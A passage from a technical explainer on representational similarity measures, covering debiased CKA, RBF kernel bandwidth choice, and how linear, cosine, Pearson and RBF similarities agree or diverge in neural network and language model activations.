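The numerator comes from the diagonal entries, which exceed the average of the other entries by 1 − c in both matrices, whatever the networks have learned. Variation in the other entries adds n s² to the denominator but nothing to the numerator on average, because their products cancel. With n = 1,000 inputs, an average score of c = 0.6 and a standard deviation of s = 0.1, the chance level is about 0.02. A narrower bandwidth that lowers the average to 0.01 and the standard deviation to 0.02 raises the chance level to about 0.71.

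The diagonal also inflates linear CKA in wide layers. If p units have independent random activations with mean 0 and variance 1, each input's dot product with itself is about p, while its dot products with other inputs vary around 0 by only about √p. The matrix of dot products, divided by p, therefore approaches the identity as the layer gets wider. By the same reasoning, the chance level of linear CKA with n inputs is about p/(p + n). For 1,000 inputs, that is 0.5 with 1,000 units and 0.99 with 100,000 units.

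In an example by Gröger and colleagues, the units of two layers each share half their variance with a counterpart in the other layer. Linear CKA is 0.25 with unlimited inputs, but approaches 1 as the layers get wider if the number of inputs is fixed.

### Correcting the bias

Brain recordings are especially vulnerable because they often have many more measurement channels than inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how much this matters for linear CKA. They first compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 units. An approximation that they cite for the chance level is

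√(p₁ / (p₁ + n + 1)) · √(p₂ / (p₂ + n + 1))

where p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of units. Over their range, it rises from 0.07 to 0.71. A corrected version of CKA correctly stayed near zero throughout.

The correction removes the diagonals. Let K° and L° be the two similarity matrices with their diagonal entries set to zero. The usual HSIC is then replaced by

HSIC*(K, L) = [tr(K°L°) + (1ᵀK°1)(1ᵀL°1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK°L°1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

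The first term adds up the products of matching scores between different inputs. The other two terms handle centring without reintroducing the diagonal entries. Debiased CKA uses HSIC* in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA. It averages about 0 for unrelated representations and can be slightly negative. The formula works for any kernel, including the RBF kernel.

Murphy and colleagues then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with functional MRI and MEG recordings of people looking at photographs. MEG measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. As one control, they shuffled the recordings so that these no longer matched the photographs. As another, they replaced the recordings with random numbers. Ordinary CKA was high even for the random numbers. For MEG, it was the same whether or not the recordings matched the photographs, and for functional MRI it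 was only slightly higher when they did. Debiased CKA was zero for both controls and for the matched MEG recordings, and slightly above zero for the matched functional MRI recordings.

Without the shuffled control, ordinary CKA would have suggested that both networks resembled both kinds of recording. Ordinary CKA also rose across the networks' layers when the recordings were shuffled, so a plausible trend can appear without any response to the particular photographs.

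The correction accounts for the limited sample of inputs, but Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, point out that experiments often sample the neurons too, which introduces a further bias. An electrode array, for example, records a few hundred cells out of millions. Gröger and colleagues found that the two kinds of correction can give very different results. On artificial data with a shared signal and independent units, an estimator by Chun and colleagues stayed near its maximum, far above debiased CKA.

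CKA doesn't always have a single true value to estimate. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that the value CKA approaches can depend on whether the number of inputs or the number of neurons grows first. In the example with half the variance shared, CKA approaches 0.25 if the number of inputs grows first and 1 if the number of neurons does. The paper proposes using the distance between the two centred matrices, which doesn't have this problem because it avoids CKA's division. With the linear kernel, however, this distance depends on the overall scale of the activations.

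An extremely small bandwidth is uninformative, and no correction can fix this. After the diagonal is removed, the closest pair of inputs has the largest score, and as σ shrinks this score becomes much larger than all the others. Debiased CKA then depends on a single pair in each representation, however many inputs the researcher used. It approaches 1 if the same two inputs are closest in both representations, and is near 0 if they are not.

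### A bandwidth sweep on image and language models

Gröger and colleagues varied the bandwidth when they re-examined the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal by Huh and colleagues that networks become more alike as they become more capable. They compared language models from three families with image models from five, 204 pairs in all, on 1,024 images with matching text. For each pair, they computed RBF CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

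To correct for chance, they shuffled the inputs of one model a few hundred times and found a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the score is below τ. For example, a score of 0.95 with a threshold of 0.94 becomes 0.17, while a score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.22. Choosing the best of many layer pairs also inflates the score, more so for deeper models. They therefore applied each shuffle to all the layers of a model and took the highest score again before setting τ. For single pairs of layers, the calibrated scores closely matched debiased CKA.

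The results depended strongly on the bandwidth:

- At σ = 0.1, the raw scores were close to 1, but the calibrated scores were about 0, and most pairs of models were no more similar than chance.
- At σ = 0.5, there was some similarity after calibration. It rose with the size of the model at first, then levelled off and fell slightly for the largest models.
- At σ = 2 and σ = 5, the similarity was significant, but after calibration it no longer rose steadily with size.

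Neighbour overlap, by contrast, was well above chance for every neighbourhood size k from 10 to 100. It rose with model size most clearly at k = 10. Gröger and colleagues conclude that image and language models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is good, but the result at σ = 0.1 is weak evidence for the second. The paper doesn't state whether σ is in units of the median distance between inputs. If it is, two inputs have to be within 0.3 medians of each other to score even 0.01, and few pairs in a wide layer are likely to be that close. Raw scores near 1 also suggest that the matrices were nearly the identity. If so, the test depends on a handful of near-duplicates, and it could fail to find agreement because the matrices contain so little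 to compare. The similarity at σ = 0.5 suggests that the models agree to some extent about slightly larger distances.

They also used CKNNA, a hybrid measure that compares dot products only between inputs that are neighbours in both models. CKNNA stayed high after calibration, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because shared neighbours alone can raise it, even if the models disagree about the distances. A more direct test would correlate the two models' distances using only the neighbours they share.

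### Very large bandwidths

When σ is much larger than all the distances, every RBF score is close to 1. The small differences that remain contain the same information as centred dot products. To see why, start from the first-order expansion of the exponential, e⁻ᵘ ≈ 1 − u for small u. For inputs i and j with activation vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, it gives

Kᵢⱼ ≈ 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²)

Expanding the squared distance gives

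Kᵢⱼ ≈ 1 − ‖xᵢ‖² / (2σ²) − ‖xⱼ‖² / (2σ²) + xᵢ·xⱼ / σ²

The first term is the same for every entry of the matrix, the second depends only on the row, and the third only on the column. Centring the matrix subtracts the averages of its rows and columns, which removes all three. Only the centred dot products remain, divided by σ². Multiplying by a constant does not change CKA, so RBF CKA approaches linear CKA.

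The running example shows how quickly this happens. The table gives the centred RBF scores, multiplied by σ² to make them comparable with the centred dot products:

| Pair | Centred dot product | RBF, σ = 10 medians | RBF, σ = 1 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | −2.78 | −2.77 | −2.22 |
| a and c | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| b and c | −4.11 | −4.10 | −2.97 |

When σ is 0.1 times the median distance, the centred scores (before multiplying by σ²) are all about −0.33. Any three inputs that are far apart compared with σ would give about the same scores.

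Alvarez's *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* proves that the limit holds for all representations and gives an example of why centring is essential. Take two inputs with activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one network and (1, 0) and (1, 1) in another. Without centring, the normalised overlap of the two linear matrices is 3/√14, or 0.80. Each network has only one distance between different inputs, so if σ is the same multiple of the median distance in both, the two RBF matrices are identical and their overlap is 1 at every bandwidth. The RBF result therefore never approaches the linear one.

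### How large is large?

The answer depends on how spread out the distances are. Alvarez defines the eccentricity ρ of a representation as the largest distance between two inputs divided by the median distance. When comparing two representations, ρ is the larger of the two values. With σ in medians, the theorem is

|RBF CKA − linear CKA| ≤ C (ρ/σ)², if σ ≥ ρ/2

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the representations. Doubling the bandwidth therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. Since the theorem doesn't give a value for C, it shows how fast the gap has to close but can't guarantee, say, a difference below 0.01 at a particular bandwidth. It also sets only an upper limit, so the two versions can agree at much smaller bandwidths.

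In the running example, ρ is 4.24/3.74, or 1.13. In high-dimensional data, the distances are often nearly equal, so ρ is close to 1. Any bandwidth well above 1 median should then give nearly linear results. Outliers and widely separated clusters raise ρ. If one input is 50 medians from the others, a bandwidth of 5 medians is large relative to the distances between ordinary pairs but small relative to the outlier's distances.

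Alvarez tested the theorem by training small networks on twelve public data sets and comparing the activations of their hidden layers, which ranged in width from a few units to 1,024. Based on these experiments, Alvarez recommends choosing a bandwidth below ρ if the aim is to detect anything that linear CKA would miss.

The later paper *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) traces the result to the kernel's geometry. The RBF kernel defines its own distances between inputs, through the 2 − 2k formula. At large bandwidths these become proportional to the original distances, so other methods that use the kernel's distances should also become linear. For example, principal component analysis with an RBF kernel approaches ordinary principal component analysis.

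The experiments in that paper used 30 data sets without passing them through a network. Their eccentricities ranged from 1.15 to 1,806. The gap between the RBF and the linear distances started to shrink in proportion to 1/σ² once the bandwidth reached about ρ. At a bandwidth of 128 medians, the gap grew roughly as ρ to the power 1.74, close to the theorem's exponent of 2. For principal component analysis, ρ predicted the first component's behaviour well, but later components sometimes needed a much larger bandwidth.

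Alvarez defined the start of convergence as the point after which the gap between the two kernels stays within 25% of its eventual 1/σ² curve. The gap can still be sizeable there, so the kernels do not necessarily agree once σ reaches ρ. A researcher who wants them to be interchangeable needs a bandwidth several times larger than ρ.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The usual choice is the median rule, which sets σ to a fixed multiple of the median distance. Kornblith and colleagues used it to make RBF CKA invariant to uniform rescaling. If every activation doubles, the distances, their median and σ all double, so every ratio d/σ stays the same. With a fixed σ, doubling the activations would have the same effect as halving the bandwidth.

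This invariance requires computing the median separately for each representation. Suppose two networks have median distances of 1 and 10, and pooling all the distances gives σ = 3 for both. In the first network, σ is 3 times the median, and a pair at the median distance has a kernel value of 0.946. In the second, σ is 0.3 times the median, and the value is 0.004. CKA then compares a nearly linear kernel matrix with one close to the identity, even if the second network's activations are the first's multiplied by ten. With pooling, CKA is still unchanged when both networks are rescaled by the same factor, but not when only one is.

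A single shared σ makes sense when the absolute scale matters. For example, a researcher may want to know whether further training has spread a network's activations farther apart. Setting σ to the median distance separately before and after that training would hide such a change.

The bandwidth set by the median rule also depends on the set of inputs. With ten equally common classes of photograph, about 90% of pairs contain photographs from different classes, so the median mostly reflects the distances between classes. If photographs of the same class are typically 0.2 medians apart, a bandwidth of 1 median gives such a pair a score of 0.98, and differences within a class barely affect the score. A bandwidth of 0.2 medians gives the pair a score of 0.61 and makes the score more sensitive to differences within a class, but pairs from different classes then score almost 0.

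This makes it risky to report RBF CKA at only one bandwidth. A result that holds at 0.4, 1 and 2 times the median is more convincing than one that appears at a single setting. The score expected by chance also changes with σ, so a fair comparison across bandwidths needs debiased CKA or a shuffled control.

The theorem and the expansion also help to explain why the RBF kernel often makes little difference. If nearly all the distances in a wide layer lie close to the median m, the kernel covers only a short stretch of its curve, and a short stretch is almost straight. For different inputs,

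k ≈ k₀ − k₀ (d² − m²) / (2σ²)

where k₀ is the score at the median distance. This holds when d² varies by much less than 2σ², even if σ itself is no larger than m. The scores between different inputs then carry nearly the same information as squared distances, which centring turns into dot products. The diagonal doesn't fit this straight line, because an input's distance to itself is 0, far from the median. Ordinary RBF CKA can therefore differ from linear CKA because of the diagonal alone, while debiased CKA would be much the same with either kernel.

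### Layer matching in 2019

The early evidence on bandwidth comes from a test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten copies of a network from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, and counted a success if it was the layer at the same depth. For a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, the success rates were:

| Version of CKA | Layers matched correctly |
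|---|---|
| Linear | 99.3% |
| RBF, σ = 0.2 medians | 80.6% |
| RBF, σ = 0.4 medians | 99.1% |
| RBF, σ = 0.8 medians | 99.3% |

Linear CKA did as well as the best RBF version and needed no bandwidth. The RBF version probably did poorly at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance because the kernel matrices approach the identity at small bandwidths, which makes all the layers start to look alike. Kornblith and colleagues found similar results with both kernels in most of their experiments and made the linear version their default. In 2024, Murphy and colleagues described the linear kernel as virtually ubiquitous.

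The results were less clear-cut in an appendix to the same work, where Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test with transformers trained to translate English into German, using the activations for 75,804 tokens. Each network had 12 sublayers, and the researchers could read the activations after any of four steps within a sublayer: normalisation, rescaling each unit, the main computation (attention or a feed-forward network), and adding the result to the residual stream.

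| Version of CKA | After normalisation | After rescaling | After the main computation | After the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| RBF, σ = 0.2 medians | 76.5% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| RBF, σ = 0.4 medians | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| RBF, σ = 0.8 medians | 80.8% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 90.0% |

After the final addition, the RBF kernel with a bandwidth of 0.4 medians matched 98.1% of the sublayers, compared with 73.6% for the linear kernel. Halving the bandwidth to 0.2 medians removed nearly all of that advantage. After the main computation, 0.8 medians did better than 0.4, so no bandwidth was best everywhere. The networks are small and old, and the test assumes that layers at the same depth are the most similar. Even so, the results give little support for using only linear CKA on transformers.

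### A separate bandwidth for each input

A single σ may be too wide for crowded regions of a representation and too narrow for sparse ones. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) avoids this by giving each input its own bandwidth. Its measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), takes its kernel from UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions.

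For each input, MKA keeps the scores of its k nearest neighbours and sets the rest to zero. A neighbour's score falls as its distance exceeds that of the nearest one, at a rate set so that every row of the matrix has the same total. An isolated input therefore has as much total weight as one in a dense cluster. The researcher chooses k but not a bandwidth. The matrix need not be symmetric, because an outlier's nearest neighbour may have many closer neighbours of its own. MKA centres only the rows, then computes the same kind of normalised overlap as CKA.

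Islam and colleagues compared MKA with RBF CKA, setting the bandwidth to the median distance and to smaller values. They also included kCKA, a simpler variant that applies the RBF kernel only to each input's nearest neighbours.

Their first test used two curved shapes, a spiral called the Swiss roll and an S-curve. Each is a bent strip, so a point has the same neighbours along the strip in both shapes, although many longer distances differ. With the bandwidth set to the median distance, RBF CKA gave the two shapes a low score, and the score rose when they distorted the S-curve until the strip disappeared. A smaller bandwidth corrected this, as did kCKA and MKA.

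In another test, they placed 500 points on five concentric rings and merged the rings one by one. A good measure should show less similarity to the original after each merge. RBF CKA failed when the bandwidth was set to the median distance but worked well with a smaller bandwidth. kCKA worked only when k was small, while MKA ranked the steps correctly for every k they tried. This is their best evidence that MKA is less sensitive to its setting.

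They also moved two clouds of points apart. RBF CKA fell as the gap grew, even at a smaller bandwidth, while MKA settled at a high value. The median rule may partly explain the fall. When both clouds have the same number of points, about half of all pairs have one point in each cloud, so the median distance tends to grow with the gap. A bandwidth set to the median, or to a fixed fraction of it, then grows too, and the kernel loses detail within each cloud.

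These artificial tests favour measures that depend only on neighbours, because Islam and colleagues counted the shapes as equivalent whenever their local structure was the same. If the distance between two clouds represents how strongly a network separates cats from dogs, a score that doesn't depend on that distance misses a real change. MKA also removes differences in density by design, since every row has the same total.

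Results on trained networks were more mixed. Islam and colleagues used ReSi, a benchmark with six tests for similarity measures. One tests whether a measure can separate networks trained with different amounts of mislabelled data. MKA had the best average rank for image networks. For networks that process graphs, it did about as well as kCKA and small-bandwidth RBF CKA. For the language models BERT and ALBERT, RBF CKA was clearly the best.

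## When the four functions agree

Two similarity functions can agree by giving the same values, by ranking pairs of inputs in the same order, or by producing the same score in a measure built on them, such as CKA. If the values are the same, the order and the score are too. The same order is enough to produce the same score in neighbour overlap and in RSA with Spearman correlation, which use only ranks, but not in CKA, which also depends on the gaps between values. Two functions that order the pairs differently can still produce the same CKA score, because CKA's centring removes some of the differences between them.

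### Vectors of equal length

Suppose every activation vector has the same norm ℓ. Then

x·y = ℓ² cos θ

d² = 2ℓ² (1 − cos θ)

RBF kernel = exp(−ℓ² (1 − cos θ) / σ²)

When all vectors have the same norm, the dot product and the RBF kernel both increase with the cosine, so all three rank pairs in the same order at any bandwidth. In the running example, a and c both have norm √14 and their cosine is 0.929, so d² is 28 × 0.0714, or 2, as before. The functions disagreed about the nearest neighbour of a only because b is twice as long as a.

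When all the vectors have the same norm ℓ, the linear kernel and cosine similarity also give the same CKA, since their matrices differ only by the factor ℓ², which doesn't affect CKA. The RBF kernel can still give a different CKA because it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

When the norms differ, the squared distance has an extra term:

d² = (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² + 2‖x‖‖y‖(1 − cos θ)

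Small differences in length can change the linear and RBF kernel scores in opposite directions. If a candidate neighbour y is as long as x but points in a somewhat different direction, making y slightly longer raises its dot product with x but lowers its RBF score, because y moves farther from x. The cosine stays the same. These changes matter more when candidates have similar scores. If two candidates have cosines of 0.50 and 0.48 with x, the linear kernel reverses their order only if the second is over 4% longer than the first.

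### Vectors with zero mean

Pearson correlation equals cosine similarity when the entries of each vector average zero. For other vectors, let m₁ and m₂ be the means of the entries, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, and r the Pearson correlation. The dot product is p(r s₁s₂ + m₁m₂) and the squared norms are p(s₁² + m₁²) and p(s₂² + m₂²), so

cos = (r s₁s₂ + m₁m₂) / √((s₁² + m₁²)(s₂² + m₂²))

For a and c, both means are 2, both variances are 2/3 and r is 0.5. The formula gives (0.33 + 4)/4.67, which is 0.929.

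The formula is easier to read in terms of t = m/√(s² + m²), the cosine of the angle between a vector and the all-ones direction:

cos = r √(1 − t₁²) √(1 − t₂²) + t₁t₂

The mean therefore matters only relative to the standard deviation, and a small ratio t has very little effect because the formula contains only products of two such ratios. If both means are a tenth of the standard deviations, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.505. If the means equal the standard deviations, it corresponds to a cosine of 0.75.

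If t is the same for every input, the relation becomes cos = t² + (1 − t²)r. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation then give different values but rank the pairs in the same order. They also give the same CKA, because centring removes the constant t² and normalisation cancels the factor 1 − t².

In practice t varies between inputs, so one Pearson correlation can correspond to many different cosines. Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, derived an equivalent formula to settle a dispute about citation data. They represented each of 24 researchers by a list of 279 zeros and ones that recorded which papers cited that researcher. According to the formula, two researchers with a correlation of 0 could have a cosine anywhere from 0.07 to 0.22. This makes 0.22 a useful threshold, because any pair with a higher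 cosine must be positively correlated.

Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation nearly coincide for word vectors. In *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019) examined three popular sets, GloVe, fastText and word2vec, and found that only 0.03% of the vectors had a mean above 0.05 in magnitude. They then compared similarity scores with human ratings of word pairs on nine data sets. In all 27 combinations of vector set and data set, the two functions' rank correlations with the ratings differed by no more than 0.01.

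Two functions can agree and both be poor choices. GloVe vectors contain a few extreme entries, which distort both functions in the same way. When Zhelezniak and colleagues compared the GloVe vectors by Spearman correlation instead, the match with human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.46 on one data set and from 0.28 to 0.34 on another.

*Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) notes that Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks. If a vector's p entries are all different, their ranks are the numbers from 1 to p, so all such ranked vectors have the same mean and norm. All four functions therefore order pairs of these ranked vectors identically. This result need not hold when entries are tied, and a ReLU layer has many ties at zero.

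### Where Pearson and cosine part

Pearson correlation and cosine similarity can also be far apart in ReLU layers. Suppose a layer has 100 units and each activation is either 0 or 1. Input x activates 40 units. Input y activates 80, including 36 of the units that x activates. Input z activates 10, all of which x also activates.

| Pair | Linear kernel | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation | Squared distance |
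|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 36 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 48 |
| x and z | 10 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 30 |

The nearest neighbour of x is y under the linear kernel and cosine similarity, but z under Pearson correlation and the RBF kernel. Input y activates almost all units, so it would share 32 with x by chance, and sharing 36 is weak evidence that the two are related. Input z would share 4 by chance but shares 10. Pearson correlation measures this excess over chance, while cosine similarity also counts the overlap expected by chance, which favours y.

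Making the layer wider doesn't generally close the gap between Pearson correlation and cosine similarity. Egghe and Leydesdorff point out that Pearson correlation approaches cosine similarity as the vectors get longer, but only if the ratio of each vector's sum to its norm stays fixed. The ratio stays fixed when the added units are zero for every input. Adding three such units to the running example raises the Pearson correlation of a and c from 0.5 to 0.875 and leaves the other three functions unchanged. If the new units are active as often as the old ones, the gap stays about the same.

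### After a normalisation layer

Many networks rescale their activation vectors between layers, which can make the four functions agree. LayerNorm, GPT-2's layer normalisation, subtracts each vector's mean and rescales the vector, then multiplies each unit by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) show in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* that before the gain and bias, every output has mean zero and norm √p. Cosine similarity then equals the Pearson correlation r, the dot product is pr, and the RBF kernel is exp(−p(1 − r)/σ²), so all four functions order the pairs identically.

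In the running example, this step turns both a and b into (−1.22, 0, 1.22) and c into (−1.22, 1.22, 0). The nearest neighbour of a is now b under the RBF kernel as well, because a and b no longer differ in length. Vectors whose entries are nearly equal to each other still end up shorter than the rest, because software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

RMSNorm, the version of layer normalisation used in Llama models, fixes the norm at √p before the gain but leaves the mean free. The linear kernel, cosine similarity and the RBF kernel therefore rank neighbours in the same order, but Pearson correlation can rank them differently. In the 100-unit example, RMSNorm changes the nearest neighbour of x under the RBF kernel from z to y, but the nearest neighbour under Pearson correlation is still z.

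Neither result holds in general with learned gains. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gains stretch the sphere of outputs into an ellipsoid unless they all have the same absolute value. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) similarly describes the full LayerNorm output as lying where a hyperplane meets an ellipsoid. With gains of 1, 1 and 2, for instance, the normalised a has norm 2.74 and the normalised c has norm 1.73. Gains of equal size but mixed sign keep the norms equal but can make the means nonzero, in which case only Pearson correlation disagrees with the other three. ScaleNorm, a less common method, uses a single gain for all units, so the norms stay exactly equal throughout training.

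How much the gains matter in practice has to be measured. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models. They measured activation vectors both in the residual stream and after the first normalisation step in each layer, with the gains applied. The table gives the standard deviation of the norms as a percentage of their mean. Its last column gives the average angle between the raw vectors and the all-ones direction. An angle of 90 degrees means that a vector's components average zero.

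| Model | Type | Spread of norms, raw | Spread of norms, normalised | Angle to all-ones, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 16% | 2% | 101.5° |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 5% | 4% | 89.6° |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 17% | 2% | 89.9° |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 27% | 3% | 88.7° |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 11% | 2% | 89.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 44% | 2% | 89.5° |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 26% | 2% | 90.0° |

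After normalisation, the activation vectors have nearly equal norms despite the gains, and the angles between them are all within about 1.3 degrees of 90. The four functions should therefore rank most pairs in the same order, except those with nearly equal similarities.

The raw residual stream comes close to meeting the zero-mean condition, but not the equal-norm condition. At the average angle, t² is below 0.001 in six of the seven models, so Pearson correlation and cosine similarity are almost equal. Even in GPT-2 XL, a correlation of 0 corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.04. However, the norms vary by more than 10% in six of the models, and the longest vector in Llama-3-8B was 45 times the average length. The linear and RBF kernels can therefore give quite different neighbours from cosine similarity, and from each other.

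Gupta and colleagues find it surprising that models with LayerNorm show these right angles even before the mean is subtracted, but in hindsight they consider it natural, because random directions in such large spaces are nearly perpendicular and the all-ones direction is arbitrary. They conclude that subtracting the mean is redundant and recommend RMSNorm. However, a single unit can still control the similarity scores when the mean is near zero. For example, a vector with all its activation in one of 4,096 units has a t of only 1/64, so its Pearson correlations and cosines are nearly equal, but both depend on that one unit.

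Some newer designs would make the norms equal in the residual stream itself. Zhang and colleagues fix the vector's norm at the start of the network and let each layer rotate the vector without changing its length. In such a network, the linear kernel, cosine similarity and the RBF kernel would give the same nearest neighbours in the residual stream at every layer.

### Squared distances and linear CKA

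The dot product and the squared distance can disagree about which inputs are neighbours and still give exactly the same CKA. To see why, expand minus half the squared distance:

−½‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = xᵢ·xⱼ − ½‖xᵢ‖² − ½‖xⱼ‖²

Let G be the matrix of dot products, E the matrix of these halved and negated squared distances, and u the column of values ½‖xᵢ‖². Then

E = G − u1ᵀ − 1uᵀ

Double centring means multiplying by H on both sides, as CKA does. Since H1 and 1ᵀH are both zero, the last two terms vanish:

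HEH = HGH

This identity is exact and holds for vectors of any length. Alvarez proves it entry by entry. In the running example, the entry of E for a and b is −7. Their rows average −2.67 and −5.33, and the whole matrix averages −3.78. Double centring gives −7 + 2.67 + 5.33 − 3.78 = −2.78, which is the centred dot product found earlier.

Linear CKA therefore compares squared distances, even though its formula contains only dot products, so shifting the activations does not change it. For the same reason, a high linear CKA is not evidence that two networks have similar dot products measured from the origin. The nearest neighbour of a is b by dot product and c by distance, but linear CKA is the same whether its matrices contain dot products or squared distances. This also holds for debiased CKA, where the row and column terms cancel in the same way.

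Williams shows that linear CKA equals a version of RSA that centres the matrices of squared distances and compares them by cosine similarity. The distances have to be squared, and without the centring the score can be quite different. Suppose one network places three inputs at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and another places them at 1, −2 and 1. The squared distances are 1, 1 and 4 in the first network and 9, 9 and 0 in the second. Linear CKA is 0, but the cosine similarity of the uncentred squared distances is 1/3. Their Pearson correlation, which some versions of RSA use, is −1. Two studies that measure the same distances can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they compare those distances differently.

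### Concentrated distances and the RBF kernel

Apart from the effect of the diagonal, RBF CKA is close to linear CKA when the bandwidth is very large or when the distances between inputs are nearly equal, as they can be in wide layers.

The squared distance between two activation vectors is a sum with one term per unit. If the units vary independently, the random differences between terms largely average out. For normally distributed activations with equal variance, the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2/p) times its mean, where p is the number of units. This ratio is 45% for 10 units and 2.2% for 4,096. With σ set to the median distance, the RBF scores in the 4,096-unit layer average 0.607 with a standard deviation of about 0.007. Over such a narrow range, the RBF kernel is almost linear in the squared distance.

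El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, proved a general version for random data in which the number of inputs and the number of dimensions grow in proportion. The dimensions may be correlated, as long as the variance in every direction stays bounded. The kernel matrix then approaches a much simpler matrix with nearly the same eigenvalues, both before and after centring. After centring, the simpler matrix consists of a multiple of the dot products, a multiple of the identity matrix, and one component that depends only on the norms. *The spectrum of random kernel matrices* (2012) extends the result to less smooth kernels.

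The identity term causes the diagonal effect in ordinary RBF CKA, and debiased CKA removes this effect. With σ at the median distance, the identity term adds about 0.09 to each diagonal entry, while the dot products add about 0.30.

The theorem also requires the bandwidth σ to grow with the layer's width, which the median rule ensures. If σ stays fixed as the layer widens, every distance becomes large compared with σ, and El Karoui shows that the matrix quickly approaches the identity instead.

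### How structured activations escape

Trained networks can break the theorem's assumptions in several ways, such as by concentrating the variance in a few directions. For normally distributed activations, the relative spread of the squared distances is √(2/R), which depends on the participation ratio R rather than the number of units. Holmström and colleagues found a layer of Qwen3-8B in which two components held 98% of the variance. R is then at most about 2, so the standard deviation of the squared distances would be roughly as large as their mean, even though the layer has thousands of units.

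Unequal norms have a different effect, which is visible when the RBF kernel is split into three factors:

exp(−‖x‖² / (2σ²)) · exp(−‖y‖² / (2σ²)) · exp(x·y / σ²)

The first two factors shrink the scores of long vectors. Suppose most vectors have the same norm and are at right angles to each other, and σ is the median distance between vectors. The RBF kernel gives two typical vectors a score of 0.607, but it gives two perpendicular vectors of twice the typical length a score of 0.135. The linear kernel gives both pairs a score of 0. El Karoui notes that later random-matrix models allow for such variation in length and produce results that differ from the standard ones.

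Clusters can also make the RBF kernel nonlinear, but two levels of distance are not enough. If all pairs within a class are equally far apart, and so are all pairs from different classes, a straight line fits the two RBF scores exactly. A third level changes this. Suppose two dogs are 0.3 medians apart, a dog and a cat 0.7, and a dog and a car 1. The table gives the position of the dog and the cat on a scale where two dogs are at 0% and the dog and the car are at 100%:

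| Function | Position of dog and cat |
|---|---|
| Squared distance | 44% |
| RBF, σ = 1 median | 50% |
| RBF, σ = 0.4 medians | 76% |

At the median bandwidth, the RBF kernel still nearly matches squared distance. At 0.4 times the median, its value for the dog and the cat is almost as low as its value for the dog and the car. Structure in the activations therefore affects the comparison only if the bandwidth is narrow enough for the kernel to respond to it.

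El Karoui recommends plotting two histograms before relying on the theorem, one of the squared norms and one of the dot products between different inputs, with both quantities divided by the number of dimensions. The norms should cluster tightly around one value and the dot products around zero. The histogram of norms is also a quick check on whether the linear kernel, cosine similarity and the RBF kernel will order pairs alike. A histogram of t provides a similar check for Pearson correlation and cosine similarity. If t is close to zero for every input, the two functions give nearly the same values, and if t is large but nearly constant, they still order pairs nearly alike.

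## How the choice changes the invariances of RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap

RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap inherit every invariance of the function used to compute the similarity matrix. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, a change to the activations that leaves the matrix the same can't affect the final score. Later steps, such as centring the matrix or ranking its entries, can only add invariances.

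The inherited invariances apply to each network separately. If the function is invariant to rotation, rotating only one network's activations does not change the score between the two networks.

The table shows which changes leave the similarity matrix the same. All scale factors are positive, and "constant added to one vector" means adding the same number to every entry.

| Function | Reordering units | Orthogonal transformation | Shift | One scale for all inputs | Separate scale for each input | Constant added to one vector |
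|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear kernel | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Cosine similarity | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Pearson correlation | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RBF kernel, fixed σ | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| RBF kernel, median rule | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Pearson correlation has a "no" for orthogonal transformations because centring over units singles out the all-ones direction, which most rotations move.

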